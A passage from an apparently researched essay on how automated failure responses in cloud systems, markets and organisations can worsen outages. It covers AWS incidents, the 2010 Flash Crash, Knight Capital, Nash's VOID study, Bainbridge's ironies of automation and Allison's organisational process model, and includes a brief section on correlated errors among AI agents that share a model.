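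Engineers tried to add capacity, but the metadata service was too overloaded to process the necessary administrative commands, another instance of the missing-resource problem. At 5:06 AM, after several failed attempts, they decided to pause requests to the metadata service. Retries fell, the commands went through, and most customers had normal service by 7:10 AM.

The pause also caused some harm. Amazon's Simple Queue Service, which passes messages between programs, had only slightly raised error rates early in the event. Its errors rose sharply once the pause took full effect at 5:45 AM, because the service could no longer read the data it needed. Unlike the storage servers' withdrawals, the pause was a choice people made, accepting a worse outage that they could end in place of a partial one.

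AWS then added capacity, began monitoring the size of the lists, reduced how often servers sent requests, and allowed more time for a response. It also planned to split the metadata service into separate instances so that one failure would affect fewer servers. These changes suit that service but evidently didn't prevent a similar loop in a different AWS system in 2025.

### Two responders that undo each other's work

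In both AWS cases, a system overloaded itself or a service it relied on. Farahbakhsh and colleagues consider a definition based on overload too narrow, because two automated responders can also keep disturbing each other in ways that look quite different from overload.

They describe an incident at a large commercial gaming platform. A cluster manager was supposed to keep a minimum number of machines active. Each active machine regularly sent it a short signal, called a heartbeat. When a heartbeat failed to arrive, the manager put that machine to sleep and woke another. After several machines crashed, the following cycle began:

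1. The remaining machines took on more work, and some became too busy to send heartbeats.
2. The manager treated them as crashed, put them to sleep, and ordered replacements.
3. Sleep took effect at once, but waking a machine took much longer, so for a while even fewer machines carried the load.
4. The replacements finally woke, became overloaded in their turn, and missed their heartbeats.

The number of active machines kept rising and falling, even after the crashed ones had recovered. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that each part responded to the shock in a stabilising way. The machines were working through excess load, and the manager was replacing machines that seemed dead. The combination was unstable largely because of the order in which the manager's two commands took effect.

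Their redesigned manager therefore delays each sleep command until the replacements are awake. The delay must be longer than the time it takes to wake a machine plus the interval after which the manager acts on a missing heartbeat. If waking takes 60 seconds and that interval is 10 seconds, the manager must wait more than 70 seconds. They proved that this version settles down after any temporary series of crashes, under simplifying assumptions such as overload ending the moment enough machines are active. However, they tested a model of the incident rather than the platform's own system.

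Farahbakhsh and colleagues also cite a case in which an air-conditioning failure made a processor overheat. A thermal manager put the machine to sleep to cool it. A load balancer treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work, which heated it again. The load balancer had no temperature data, and the researchers point out that software designers rarely include temperature in their models.

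### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

In the gaming case, one company ran both responders, so its engineers could at least examine them together. Financial markets have no single operator, because different firms own the trading programs. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and securities, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and adds an analysis of individual trades.

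At 2:32 PM, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The market was already fragile. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, buyers' waiting orders for the E-mini had fallen from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion.

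The fund used a program that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule is reasonable in a calm market, where high volume usually means many buyers, so a seller can trade more without moving the price. That afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. About ten minutes later they began selling to reduce their holdings, and were soon passing contracts rapidly among themselves, as The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) recounts. This raised the volume with little net buying, so the fund's program sold faster. Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, identifies this feedback loop as the cause of the crash.

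The 9 percent rule could not have produced much feedback without the other programs. In a simplified example, the fund's program sells 100 contracts. If nobody resells them, the sale adds 100 to the volume and raises the next minute's target by 9, so the effect quickly dies out. If traders resell each contract ten times, the same sale adds 1,100 to the volume and raises the target by 99, so the program's selling almost sustains itself.

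By 2:45 PM the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010) show the S&P 500 down 4.35 percent for the day at 2:40 and 8.58 percent a few minutes later. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day.

At 2:45:28, another scripted response ended the fall. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, had a rule that paused trading when a chain of triggered orders was about to move the price too far. For five seconds, traders could submit, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction, and prices steadied before beginning to rise. The fall stopped even though the fund's program still had more than half of its contracts left to sell.

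The pause covered only the E-mini. Arbitrage programs, which profit from price differences between markets, had already spread the selling to ordinary shares by buying the futures and selling the shares. Many small investors also had standing orders to sell if a price fell far enough, and these were now triggered when few buyers were left. Between 2:40 and 3:00 PM, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level.

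People still disagree about how much the fund's program was to blame. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never placed orders for immediate execution. If so, it waited for buyers to come to it and would have put less direct pressure on the price. But researchers cited by Kirilenko and colleagues found that about half of its orders were for immediate execution. Another study found signs of trouble in the flow of orders hours before the crash. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit".

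The role of high-frequency traders is also in dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of their paper that these traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile. In the published version, they report that the traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. Both can be true if behaviour that was harmless on the three previous days did damage in a market with very few buyers. The combined net holdings of these traders and other short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they were unlikely to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts.

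### AI agents that share a model

The programs in the Flash Crash had different owners and different rules, and some were buying while others sold. AI agents with different owners could still have very similar judgment if they are built on the same language model. If one misreads a pattern of telemetry, the others may misread it the same way at the same moment.

Suppose ten companies run services in the same cloud region, and each has an agent that can move its work to a neighbouring region. That region has room for only three of the companies. When a harmless network delay occurs, each agent has a 5 percent chance of mistaking it for an outage and moving. If their errors are independent, the chance that four or more move and overload the neighbouring region is about 0.1 percent. If they all share one model and always make the same mistake, the chance is 5 percent, roughly fifty times as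 high. Each delay causes an average of 0.5 mistaken moves in both cases.

Shared errors also weaken automated review. If one agent checks another and each independently misses 5 percent of problems, both miss one problem in 400. If they always miss the same problems, both miss one in 20, the same rate as a single agent.

Real agents should fall somewhere between these extremes, because companies give them different instructions, tools and data. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because a developer who corrects an error can correct it for everyone. Unlike a fixed retry rule, an agent might detect that its own restarts are making things worse and stop, although this is harder when the damage shows up in another company's telemetry.

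Farahbakhsh et al. and Huang et al. studied conventional software, so applying their findings to AI agents is an inference. But the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on how a responder makes its choice. The gaming platform's manager would have caused the same swings if a language model had issued the sleep and wake commands with the same timing. Agents that share a model may also share the computers that run it. A large outage would activate many agents at once. If their requests slowed the model service and they retried, they could create a retry storm in the system they needed for the repair.

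A company can't detect most of this by testing its agent in isolation. In the ten-company example, it would correctly measure a 5 percent error rate whether or not the other nine agents would make the same mistake.

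## How often must people step in, and why is it hard?

In most of the outages described so far, engineers had to step in, often to switch automation off or hold work back. Courtney Nash tried to measure how common this is. She heads the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which collects public reports of software failures.

### The VOID study

People had to intervene in 75 percent of the incidents that Nash (2024) analyzed in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*. She searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancer", "self-healing" and "retry storm", found 459 matches, and kept 189 for her final dataset. She then coded each report for manual intervention and for whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair, helped with the solution, or appeared among the follow-up tasks.

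In its announcement of the study, the VOID (2024) added that automation often played several roles in the same incident. Automation made some incidents worse through retry storms or unexpected interactions with other components, and in others it hindered engineers who needed logs.

According to the announcement, people must step in 75 percent of the time "when automation doesn't work as intended". Nash's wording, which fits her method better, applies the figure to all incidents that involved automation. These include incidents where the automation worked as intended, such as when a monitor correctly detects a failed disk and an engineer replaces it.

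The 189 reports are not a random sample, and this matters much more than the margin of error, which would be about six percentage points either way if the sample were random.

### What public reports leave out

People usually don't write a report when software restarts a crashed server in ten seconds. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Spotlight on Safety* describes a similar pattern in chemical plants, where an automated system typically tries to correct a disturbance first and the operations team takes over only if it can't. Public reports therefore mostly cover the cases that automation failed to handle.

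Suppose a company has 10,000 faults a year. Automation repairs 9,900 of them and people have to step in for the other 100, so the true intervention rate is 1 percent. The company publishes reports on 30 of the faults that needed people, because customers noticed them, and on 10 of the faults that automation repaired. In those 40 reports, the intervention rate is 75 percent.

The table shows which true rates would produce Nash's figure, depending on how much more likely a company is to publish a report when people had to step in.

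| Likelihood of a report when people stepped in, compared with when they did not | Share of all faults that needed people |
|---|---|
| The same | 75% |
| 10 times higher | 23% |
| 100 times higher | 3% |
| 300 times higher | 1% |

Outsiders don't know which row is closest to the truth. A company could fairly easily work out its own rate by counting every automatic restart and failover in its logs and checking how often an engineer had to follow up.

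The 75 percent figure could also be too low, even for published incidents, because engineers may have intervened without the reports mentioning it. Nash acknowledged that a public report gives only a partial view of an incident, according to Recall's *Courtney Nash Discusses Incident Management, Automation, and the VOID Report* (2024), a machine-made summary of an interview.

Although the figure gives almost no information about how often automation fails, it is still useful to a manager who wonders whether better automation means fewer engineers on call. It suggests that someone will probably have to step in by hand when an incident involves automation and is serious enough to become public.

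### Hochstein's conjecture

Lorin Hochstein made a stronger claim in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017). He proposed that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either someone trying to fix a minor problem by hand or unexpected behavior from a subsystem whose main purpose was to improve reliability.

His three examples all come from AWS. In February 2017, an engineer investigating a slow billing system set off an outage of S3, Amazon's storage service. In October 2012, a program that monitored the health of storage servers had a memory leak. In September 2015, healthy storage servers took themselves out of service during a DynamoDB outage. The October 2025 disruption also fits, since it involved a clean-up routine and a rollback pointer.

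A plausible reason for the pattern is that a reliable system survives the failure of any single part, so a major outage requires something that can affect many parts at once, as repair tools and safeguards often can. But Hochstein formed the conjecture by reading incidents like these, so they can't be used to test it.

A fair test would start from a list of major incidents at several companies, drawn up before anyone had read the details. Two people would independently judge whether each incident met either condition. They would do the same for minor incidents and for less reliable systems, because the conjecture predicts a difference. They would need a strict definition of "involve", since almost every large cloud outage includes a load balancer or a retry rule. They would also have to account for how much of the system exists to make it reliable. If half the software does, about half of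 all software faults should occur there by chance.

Nobody seems to have published such a test, though it has become easier to do. *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis* (Aldea, 2025) used a language model to extract causes, severity and remedies from 348 VOID reports, with over 80 percent accuracy on a subset labelled by hand. More than half of the incidents stemmed from software changes. This doesn't settle the question either way, because a routine change can expose a fault in a safeguard, and Aldea's categories don't show whether the part that failed was a safeguard.

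### The telephone network in the 1990s

An older study partly tests the conjecture. Kuhn (1997), in *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network*, analysed the outages that US telephone companies had to report to their regulator between April 1992 and March 1994. Each affected more than 30,000 customers. The network was available more than 99.999 percent of the time, so it was reliable enough for the conjecture to apply.

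Of the 44 outages that Kuhn attributed to software, 31 (70 percent) came from errors in recovery mode, when the software was already dealing with another problem. About half of the software in a telephone switch existed to detect and correct errors, so recovery code seems to have caused more than its share of software failures, although it presumably ran much less often than the rest.

However, software caused only 2 percent of the downtime, measured as customers affected multiplied by minutes. Overloads caused 44 percent and natural events 18 percent. Recovery-mode errors account for about a tenth of all 303 outages, far from "most". Errors by the companies' own staff caused another 77 outages, many during maintenance, but Kuhn's categories don't show how many of those staff were trying to fix a minor fault. His data support Hochstein's idea for software failures but don't prove it for major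 incidents in general.

Kuhn thought automated recovery worked very well in telephone switches and was worth the added complexity, partly because people could back it up. Operators watched the switches around the clock and could usually change the software while the switches were running. They corrected many failures in under an hour, sometimes just by restarting a switch. They had time because calls could bypass a failed switch.

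### Bainbridge's ironies

Operators of newer systems often have less time and know less about what the automation is doing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial plants and other automated systems. Barry Strauch later credited her with showing that automation fundamentally changes the operator's job and with anticipating problems that went on to cause accidents.

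Nash condenses the paper into four ironies:

1. People design the automation, and people then have to deal with the consequences its designers did not foresee.
2. Operators whose work the automation has taken over must monitor whether it is working properly.
3. Putting things right takes more knowledge than running the system normally.
4. Designers train operators to follow instructions, then rely on them in situations that the instructions do not cover.

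The third and fourth apply to the EC2 lease manager in October 2025. Automation had renewed the leases without help until then, so nobody had needed a recovery procedure, and AWS's engineers didn't have one.

Stepping in also gets harder over time because operators get less practice. An engineer who moves traffic between data centres by hand every week learns which services are slow to start and which depend on each other. If automated failover takes over that work, the engineer may do it by hand only once a year, when failover has gone wrong. AIChE calls the resulting decline in operators' skills the paradox of automation. Bainbridge concluded that operators may matter even more as control systems improve.

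Nash applies the same reasoning to AI, and thinks more AI will require more experts. In Google's *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*, she recalls a conference talk about metastable failures whose speaker said his team had "stumbled upon" the solutions. When she asked how, the answer was essentially that some very capable people had turned up and worked them out. Her prediction about AI is based on experience, and the 75 percent figure doesn't establish it.

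### Losing track, and trusting too much

Situation awareness means knowing what a system is doing, understanding why, and being able to anticipate what it will do next. Operators can lose it even when a dashboard shows all the relevant telemetry. Running a system by hand keeps them up to date because they have to look at it to make each small decision. When they only monitor it, they don't have that reason to look, and nothing happens for long periods.

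In 2016, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot driving system and wrote that he had got so comfortable that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) cite his case in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* to show that people who know a system well can still stop paying attention. Airline pilots face a milder version of the problem. Hampton (2016) told the US aviation regulator in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* that pilots now spend most of their time monitoring systems.

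Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, where people fail to act because the automation did not alert them, from errors of commission, where they follow its wrong advice. An on-call engineer makes an error of omission by ignoring customers' complaints because every monitor is green, and an error of commission by approving an agent's proposal to restart a healthy database.

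People sometimes keep trusting an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. Those in charge at the UK Post Office found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, were thieves than that the accounting software was faulty. The software's errors led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters.

People can also trust automation too little, and Kahn and colleagues include a military case in which this did harm. Operators need trust that matches how reliable the system is, which is hard to achieve when errors are rare. Suppose an agent's proposals are right 99 times in 100, and a proper check takes five minutes. A reviewer would then spend more than eight hours on checks for each error found. Many people would start to skim, and on most days this would do no harm.

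In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk that applies Bainbridge's paper to AI in incident response, Reed argues that over-reliance on AI can double recovery times. He draws on stories of real incidents, so the doubling is better read as a possibility than as an average.

### Eighteen aviation incidents and accidents

Automation can also obstruct a person who is paying attention. Rayo and colleagues (2025) studied this by re-analysing eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. They traced how the automated systems behaved in each event, and how mismatches between the crew's actions, the machines' actions and the actual situation developed and were resolved. David Woods, an Ohio State University researcher who has long studied how people work with automation, lists their findings in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025).

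According to the findings, automated systems sometimes counteracted or overrode the crew's attempts to fix a worsening situation. They could also hide each other's faults. When one system compensates for another, everything looks normal until it no longer can, and by then the aircraft may be in an unusual state that is harder to recover from. A cloud service can fail in much the same way. An autoscaler that adds servers to offset a memory leak will keep response times normal until it reaches its limit. The engineer who gets the alert will then have a larger problem and less spare capacity than if the leak had been visible on the first day.

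Other difficulties concern diagnosis. Safeguards that missed a failure delayed or misled the crew, and false alerts prompted them to take the wrong action. Too many alerts could hide the important one, as also happened to AWS's engineers in October 2025. Connections between systems spread faults that would otherwise have stayed isolated, and in a complex set of systems they could make supposedly independent backups fail together.

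Crews could also be unsure which system had authority over what, because the automation changed its configuration without clearly indicating the change. Control could return to the pilots abruptly and late. Automation that misbehaved also made events unfold faster, sometimes in phases of flight that were already busy.

Rayo and colleagues also found that crews were central to resolving these problems by reconfiguring the automation, much as AWS's engineers did in October 2025.

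Eighteen cases can show how automation gets in the way, but not how often. The study's title refers to automation helping as well as hindering, yet all six of its main findings are about hindrance. A 2006 Volpe Center review has the same limit. It examined 37 accidents in aviation, process control and other fields, all selected because people had been interacting with automation. Pilots are also fairly well placed to step in, because they train for emergencies on the aircraft they fly, whereas engineers often face combinations of software that nobody has seen fail before.

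### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of unintended automated trading. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight's operators faced the same problem as operators of a runaway automated response, although the software was not responding to a fault.

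Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to this function when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012, a technician missed one of the eight servers when installing new software. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When the market opened, 212 orders with that setting reached the missed server, which kept sending smaller orders without registering that the originals were complete.

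This produced 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw an unusually large position building as soon as the market opened, but several kinds of trade ended up in the same account, so they couldn't quickly tell which trades had caused it. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits that applied. It also fell behind when volumes were high, so some of its reports were wrong.

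The engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This was reasonable, since the trouble had started on the new software's first day, but it activated the old function on those servers too. The program lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so the engineers had very little time to test a theory.

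Knight had also missed an earlier chance to catch the problem. Starting at 8:01 AM, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old function. Nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC also found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. With clearer guidance, the engineers could have stopped the losses before looking for the cause.

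### Repairing a network without being able to see it

Engineers at AWS had more time on 7 December 2021, but they lost their usual tools. AWS runs its monitoring, internal DNS and parts of EC2's management system on an internal network, separate from the main network for customers' applications. According to AWS (2021), an automated activity to add capacity to a service began at 7:30 AM Pacific time and triggered unexpected behaviour in many programs on the internal network. The programs made so many connection attempts that they overwhelmed the devices linking the two networks. The resulting delays made the programs retry, which kept the devices congested.

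The congestion cut off the operators' real-time monitoring data. They worked from logs instead, noticed DNS errors, and spent the first two hours moving DNS traffic away from the congested devices. By 9:28 AM this had fixed the DNS errors and helped several services, but the congestion remained, and the operators still had no real-time monitoring data. The devices did not fully recover until 2:22 PM, almost seven hours after the start.

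AWS gives three reasons for the slow progress. The operators could not see the problem properly, and the systems they would normally use to deploy a fix ran on the same congested network. They also worked cautiously, because most customers' applications were still running and a careless change could have broken them. This caution made the outage longer, but it avoided the mistake made at Knight, where acting quickly on a wrong theory increased the loss.

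Customers also lacked information. Congestion stopped AWS's public status page from switching to its standby region, so updates began only at 8:22 AM, and customers could not open support cases until 2:25 PM.

The programs on the internal network were supposed to retry less often during congestion. AWS had tested this behaviour well, but a defect that had gone unnoticed for years kept it from working that day. Afterwards AWS switched off the automated scaling that had started the event. It could do this because the systems it scaled already had enough capacity.

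### When a slower response would have cost more

All these cases show the harm automation caused but not the harm it prevented. A supporter of automation can fairly argue that engineers handling every fault themselves would have caused more harm in total because they are slower. Aviation offers some support for this. Hampton, in the same report that warned about monitoring, wrote that advances in automation had contributed significantly to safety. *A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations*, a study of US accident records from 1983 to 1999, found that mechanical problems made a statistically significant contribution to total accidents but automation problems did not. However, the study had only about sixteen years of data and could easily have missed a real effect.

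Knight's case also supports the reply. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. At their average rate of growth, Knight's positions would have passed that limit in about a second, so only an automatic stop could have reacted in time.

Fixing faults quickly can save much more time than occasional long outages add. Suppose a service has 1,000 faults a year and a person takes 15 minutes to fix each one, for a total of 250 hours. If automation fixes 990 of them in ten seconds each but turns the other ten into four-hour outages, the total falls to about 43 hours, roughly a sixth as long, even though all the reports about the automation will describe those ten outages.

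The answer changes if the disasters also affect more people. Suppose an ordinary fault affects 1 percent of customers and each of the ten outages affects everyone. Manual repair then results in the equivalent of 2.5 hours of complete outage a year, and automation results in 40. This comparison is biased against automation in one respect, because it assumes that people never turn a small fault into a large one. An engineer investigating S3's billing system did this in 2017.

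## Can an organisation act without anyone having decided?

Large organisations used prepared procedures long before cloud platforms did. Political scientists noticed that these procedures could produce actions that looked like decisions but were not. Graham Allison developed the best-known version of this idea to explain the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba.

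In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) observed that analysts usually explain what a government does by asking what goal it was pursuing, as if the government were one person. He compared this to watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. A viewer would assume that a single player was moving the pieces according to a plan. In Allison's alternative, the organisational process model, several loosely allied organisations each move their own pieces by their own routines.

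### Allison's premises

The model starts from the premise that a navy or a ministry can get hundreds of people to act together reliably only if they follow standard procedures. Allison's example is a football team, whose eleven players can't each do whatever seems best, so the quarterback calls a play they have all rehearsed.

Procedures take time to rehearse, so people have to prepare them before a crisis. An organisation therefore enters a crisis with a limited set of procedures, designed for the situations its members expected. According to Allison, Tsar Nicholas could order only full mobilisation or none in 1914, because the Russian army had no procedure for a partial one.

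Leaders can start a procedure or interfere with it, but they seldom control its details. Allison wrote that they can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" what large organisations do. They also come to a problem late, after the organisation has followed its existing routines to gather information and begin responding.

A government's action may be an output of its routines rather than a choice. In that case, the best guide to what an organisation does today is what it did yesterday. By 7 December 1941, the American naval commander at Pearl Harbor had received a formal war warning and a notice that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. The Navy still did much the same that day as the day before. Someone who assumes a single decision-maker has to explain this by mass incompetence or a conspiracy, but Allison could explain it simply by a routine that the warnings had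 not changed.

Allison presented all this as a set of tendencies, and he accepted that organisations learn, usually slowly but sometimes quickly after a disaster. He also didn't think routines were foolish. A suitable procedure gives better results on average than treating every case afresh, though it handles unusual cases poorly.

### Performance programs

Allison drew much of this from earlier work on organisations, including that of Herbert Simon and James March. In *Organizations*, March and Simon called a set of organised responses a "performance program" if a stimulus sets it off with little or no search for alternatives. One of their examples was a fire station, where the alarm starts the whole response without any debate about whether to go. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) list the 1958 book among several works that compare organisational routines to computer programs.

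Simon thought better of routines than Allison did. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) traces this difference to where each man started. Simon began with individuals who can attend to very little at once, and routines let such people achieve things that none of them could manage alone. Allison began with a perfectly rational decision-maker, and any routine looks like a handicap by comparison. Bendor and Hammond ask how well the United States could have run a blockade if it had had to invent every procedure on the spot. The choice of standard matters just as much for automation, since a failover rule that can look clumsy compared with an ideal engineer may still do very well compared with a real one working at three in the morning.

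### The air strike that Kennedy was not offered

In October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers soon narrowed the options to an air strike and a naval blockade. At first, Kennedy and most of his advisers preferred the air strike. They had in mind a "surgical" attack that would destroy the missiles and little else, and they left the details to the Air Force.

The Air Force already had contingency plans for Cuba. The plan it produced called for extensive bombing of missile sites, storage depots, airports and the artillery facing the American naval base at Guantánamo. The advisers were bewildered to hear that this could take 500 sorties (single flights by single aircraft). Air Force planners had classified the missiles as mobile, which meant they might be gone when the bombers arrived. The planners therefore believed that only extensive bombing would work, and they did not study a smaller strike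 in detail during the first week.

On Sunday 21 October, Kennedy asked again, and the head of Tactical Air Command told him he could not guarantee that a surgical strike would be more than 90 percent effective. Kennedy announced the blockade the next day. In the second week, civilian experts looked into what "mobile" meant and found that the missiles would take six days to move and reassemble. The surgical strike then became a real option.

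Kennedy did decide here, but the Air Force's routine affected which options he believed he had, through a label that was accurate in one sense but misleading for his purpose. AWS's failed health checks in October 2025 were misleading in a similar way.

### A missile test in the middle of the crisis

Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes an account of an event closer to action without choice, from the political scientist Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). When American forces went on higher alert, an Atlas intercontinental missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test flight scheduled for later that week. Crews put nuclear warheads on nine other missiles at the base. They left the test missile as it was and launched it at 4:00 AM on 26 October, without further orders from Washington.

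The Soviet Union might have detected the launch and mistaken it for an attack. It had no early-warning satellites in orbit at the time, and nobody knows whether it noticed the launch by other means.

In *How Vandenberg Became a 'One-Stop Shop for Peace Activists'*, Sagan told Bowlus that the launch was "mindlessness" and not a provocation. Others suspect that somebody at the base wanted to send Moscow a message. Sagan found that nobody in Washington had known about the launch and that nobody investigated it afterwards, so a deliberate local decision remains possible. But nobody took credit for the launch, and the simpler explanation is that the test stayed on the schedule.

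If Sagan is right, the crew at Vandenberg acted on a stale premise, as AWS's slow Enactor did when it applied an outdated plan. Officers had approved the test for an ordinary week, but the crew carried it out while the base was preparing for nuclear war.

### From the Navy to the automated playbook

Most of Allison's premises apply to an automated playbook. Engineers prepare it in advance for the faults they expect, and by the time operators respond, its first actions have already changed the situation. When AWS's engineers switched off load-balancer failover, they could only leave it fully on or turn it off entirely, as far as AWS's account shows, much as the Tsar had to choose between full mobilisation and none. AWS later announced a limit on how much capacity a failover can remove, which is roughly like preparing a plan for partial mobilisation in advance.

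Software is also easier to command than a navy. In October 1962 the CIA and the Air Force spent days arguing over whose pilots should fly over Cuba. A script has no budget or territory to defend, so an operator who can reach the off switch can shut it down without that kind of dispute.

A script, however, leaves people less time to reconsider. Allison complained that standard procedures make organisations sluggish, but the delay can be useful. Civilian experts had a second week to discover what "mobile" meant, whereas Knight Capital's engineers had only minutes to find the fault in their system.

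The comparison fails most seriously because the person who carries out a procedure can notice circumstances it doesn't cover. Suppose a benefits office tells its clerks to stop payments to anyone who has not answered three letters. A clerk may notice that all of this week's cases live in a town that has flooded, and ask a supervisor whether the post is getting through. A load balancer that removes servers after three missed checks cannot detect a flood unless somebody has given it a measurement of flooding.

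When people carry out a procedure, they have a chance to correct it each time, though they often obey without asking. People at Vandenberg must have known about the crisis, since armed guards were escorting the engineers who readied the missiles, yet the test went ahead. But the base's officials delayed test flights in 2013 and 2022, during periods of tension with North Korea and Russia, because they did not want anyone to mistake a test for an attack.

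### The procedure as written and as performed

Research on organisational routines can describe more exactly what automation removes. In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, Feldman and Pentland distinguish two aspects of a routine. The ostensive aspect is its structure, roughly what engineers mean by "our failover procedure". The performative aspect is the specific actions that specific people take at particular times and places. They argue that routines are a source of change as well as stability, contrary to the older view that routines mainly produce inertia.

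*Dynamics of Organizational Routines* (Feldman, D'Adderio and Salvato, 2014) puts written rules, such as a runbook, in a third category, the material aspect, together with equipment. So a team's runbook, its shared understanding of the procedure, and what its members have actually done may all differ.

Suppose on-call engineers have a runbook with instructions to restart the payment service, wait two minutes, and then restart the cache. They have learned that a weekly job slows the service down on Mondays, so on those days they wait ten minutes. Nobody has updated the runbook, because everyone who uses it knows this. Then someone automates the runbook by turning its text into code. On the first Monday, the script waits two minutes and restarts the cache too early.

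The script followed the document correctly, but the document left out a correction that the team understood and made on Mondays. Automation carries over only what somebody has written down. People following a runbook can depart from the text, and a departure that works may become part of how the team understands the procedure. Automation ends that process because a script repeats its instructions until somebody edits them.

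Departing from a runbook can also do harm. The technician at Knight who updated only seven of eight servers departed from the intended procedure, and a script would probably have updated all eight. Before automating a runbook, a team can compare it with records of what engineers typed during past incidents. If engineers regularly skipped or changed a step, either the runbook is wrong or they had a bad habit, and the team needs to find out which.

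### Did the leaders choose after all?

The political scientist Stephen Krasner thought that Allison and like-minded scholars excused leaders too readily. In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), he accepted that large organisations need standard procedures, but pointed out that the president appoints the heads of departments, decides whose advice reaches him, and can give a task to a different agency. Krasner argued that a department sets its own policy only when the president has not paid attention, and that what the president attends to depends on his values. He called the opposite view dangerous because, if officials cannot control the bureaucracy, voters have no reason to punish them for what it does.

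He also doubted that the Air Force's estimate mattered much in 1962. The president's brother Robert Kennedy objected to a surprise attack on moral grounds, and a blockade left the air strike available for later. The president had reason to distrust military estimates after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The president might well have chosen the blockade even if the Air Force had offered him a surgical strike.

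Krasner found Allison more convincing on how the Navy and others carried out decisions. Although Kennedy gave the blockade almost all his time, the Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to surface before he and his advisers knew of any contact with Soviet vessels. Krasner also conceded that a president who is short of time in a crisis may have to accept options he could otherwise have changed. Time is almost always short when an automated playbook runs. Krasner's argument still applies to the people in charge of the playbook, but he would hold them responsible for the choices they made beforehand, when they set its thresholds and permissions.

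### Doubts about the Cuban evidence

Allison claimed that the Navy disobeyed Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy had reportedly ordered it to move the blockade line closer to Cuba, to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more time. Allison calculated from the position of the first boarding, on 26 October, that the destroyer involved must have been on the original line, 500 miles out. He admitted that his reconstruction was somewhat speculative.

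The distances are also uncertain. In Krasner's summary of Allison's book, Kennedy ordered the Navy to come in from 800 miles to 500. If that was the order, a destroyer on the 500-mile line was where Kennedy wanted it.

The account of how the missiles were discovered has similar problems. Ten days passed between the decision to send a spy plane over western Cuba and the flight that found them, and Allison blamed disputes between agencies for most of the delay. Krasner attributed only five days to the disputes, and the rest to an engine failure and bad weather. Allison and Philip Zelikow revised the book in 1999, but the historian Barton Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2000) that the new edition fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

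These doubts weaken Allison's history more than his general idea. The AWS outage is in some ways better evidence for that idea, because AWS could reconstruct which program did what without having to guess at anyone's motives.

### How simple rules become hard to predict

Bendor and Hammond criticise the model itself. They find it hard to tell what Allison assumed, especially whether his organisations share a goal or pursue conflicting ones. The trouble was political if the Navy wanted something different from Kennedy, but it was a coordination problem if everyone wanted the same thing and still got in each other's way. Bendor and Hammond think coordination deserves study in its own right. AWS's three Enactors are a pure example of a coordination problem, since they all had the same job, yet together they deleted the addresses.

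Their other main objection concerns prediction. Allison treated organisations that follow simple rules as fairly predictable, but simple rules can produce complicated behaviour. One of their examples is a rule that calculates each number from the one before:

next = 3.7 × current × (1 − current)

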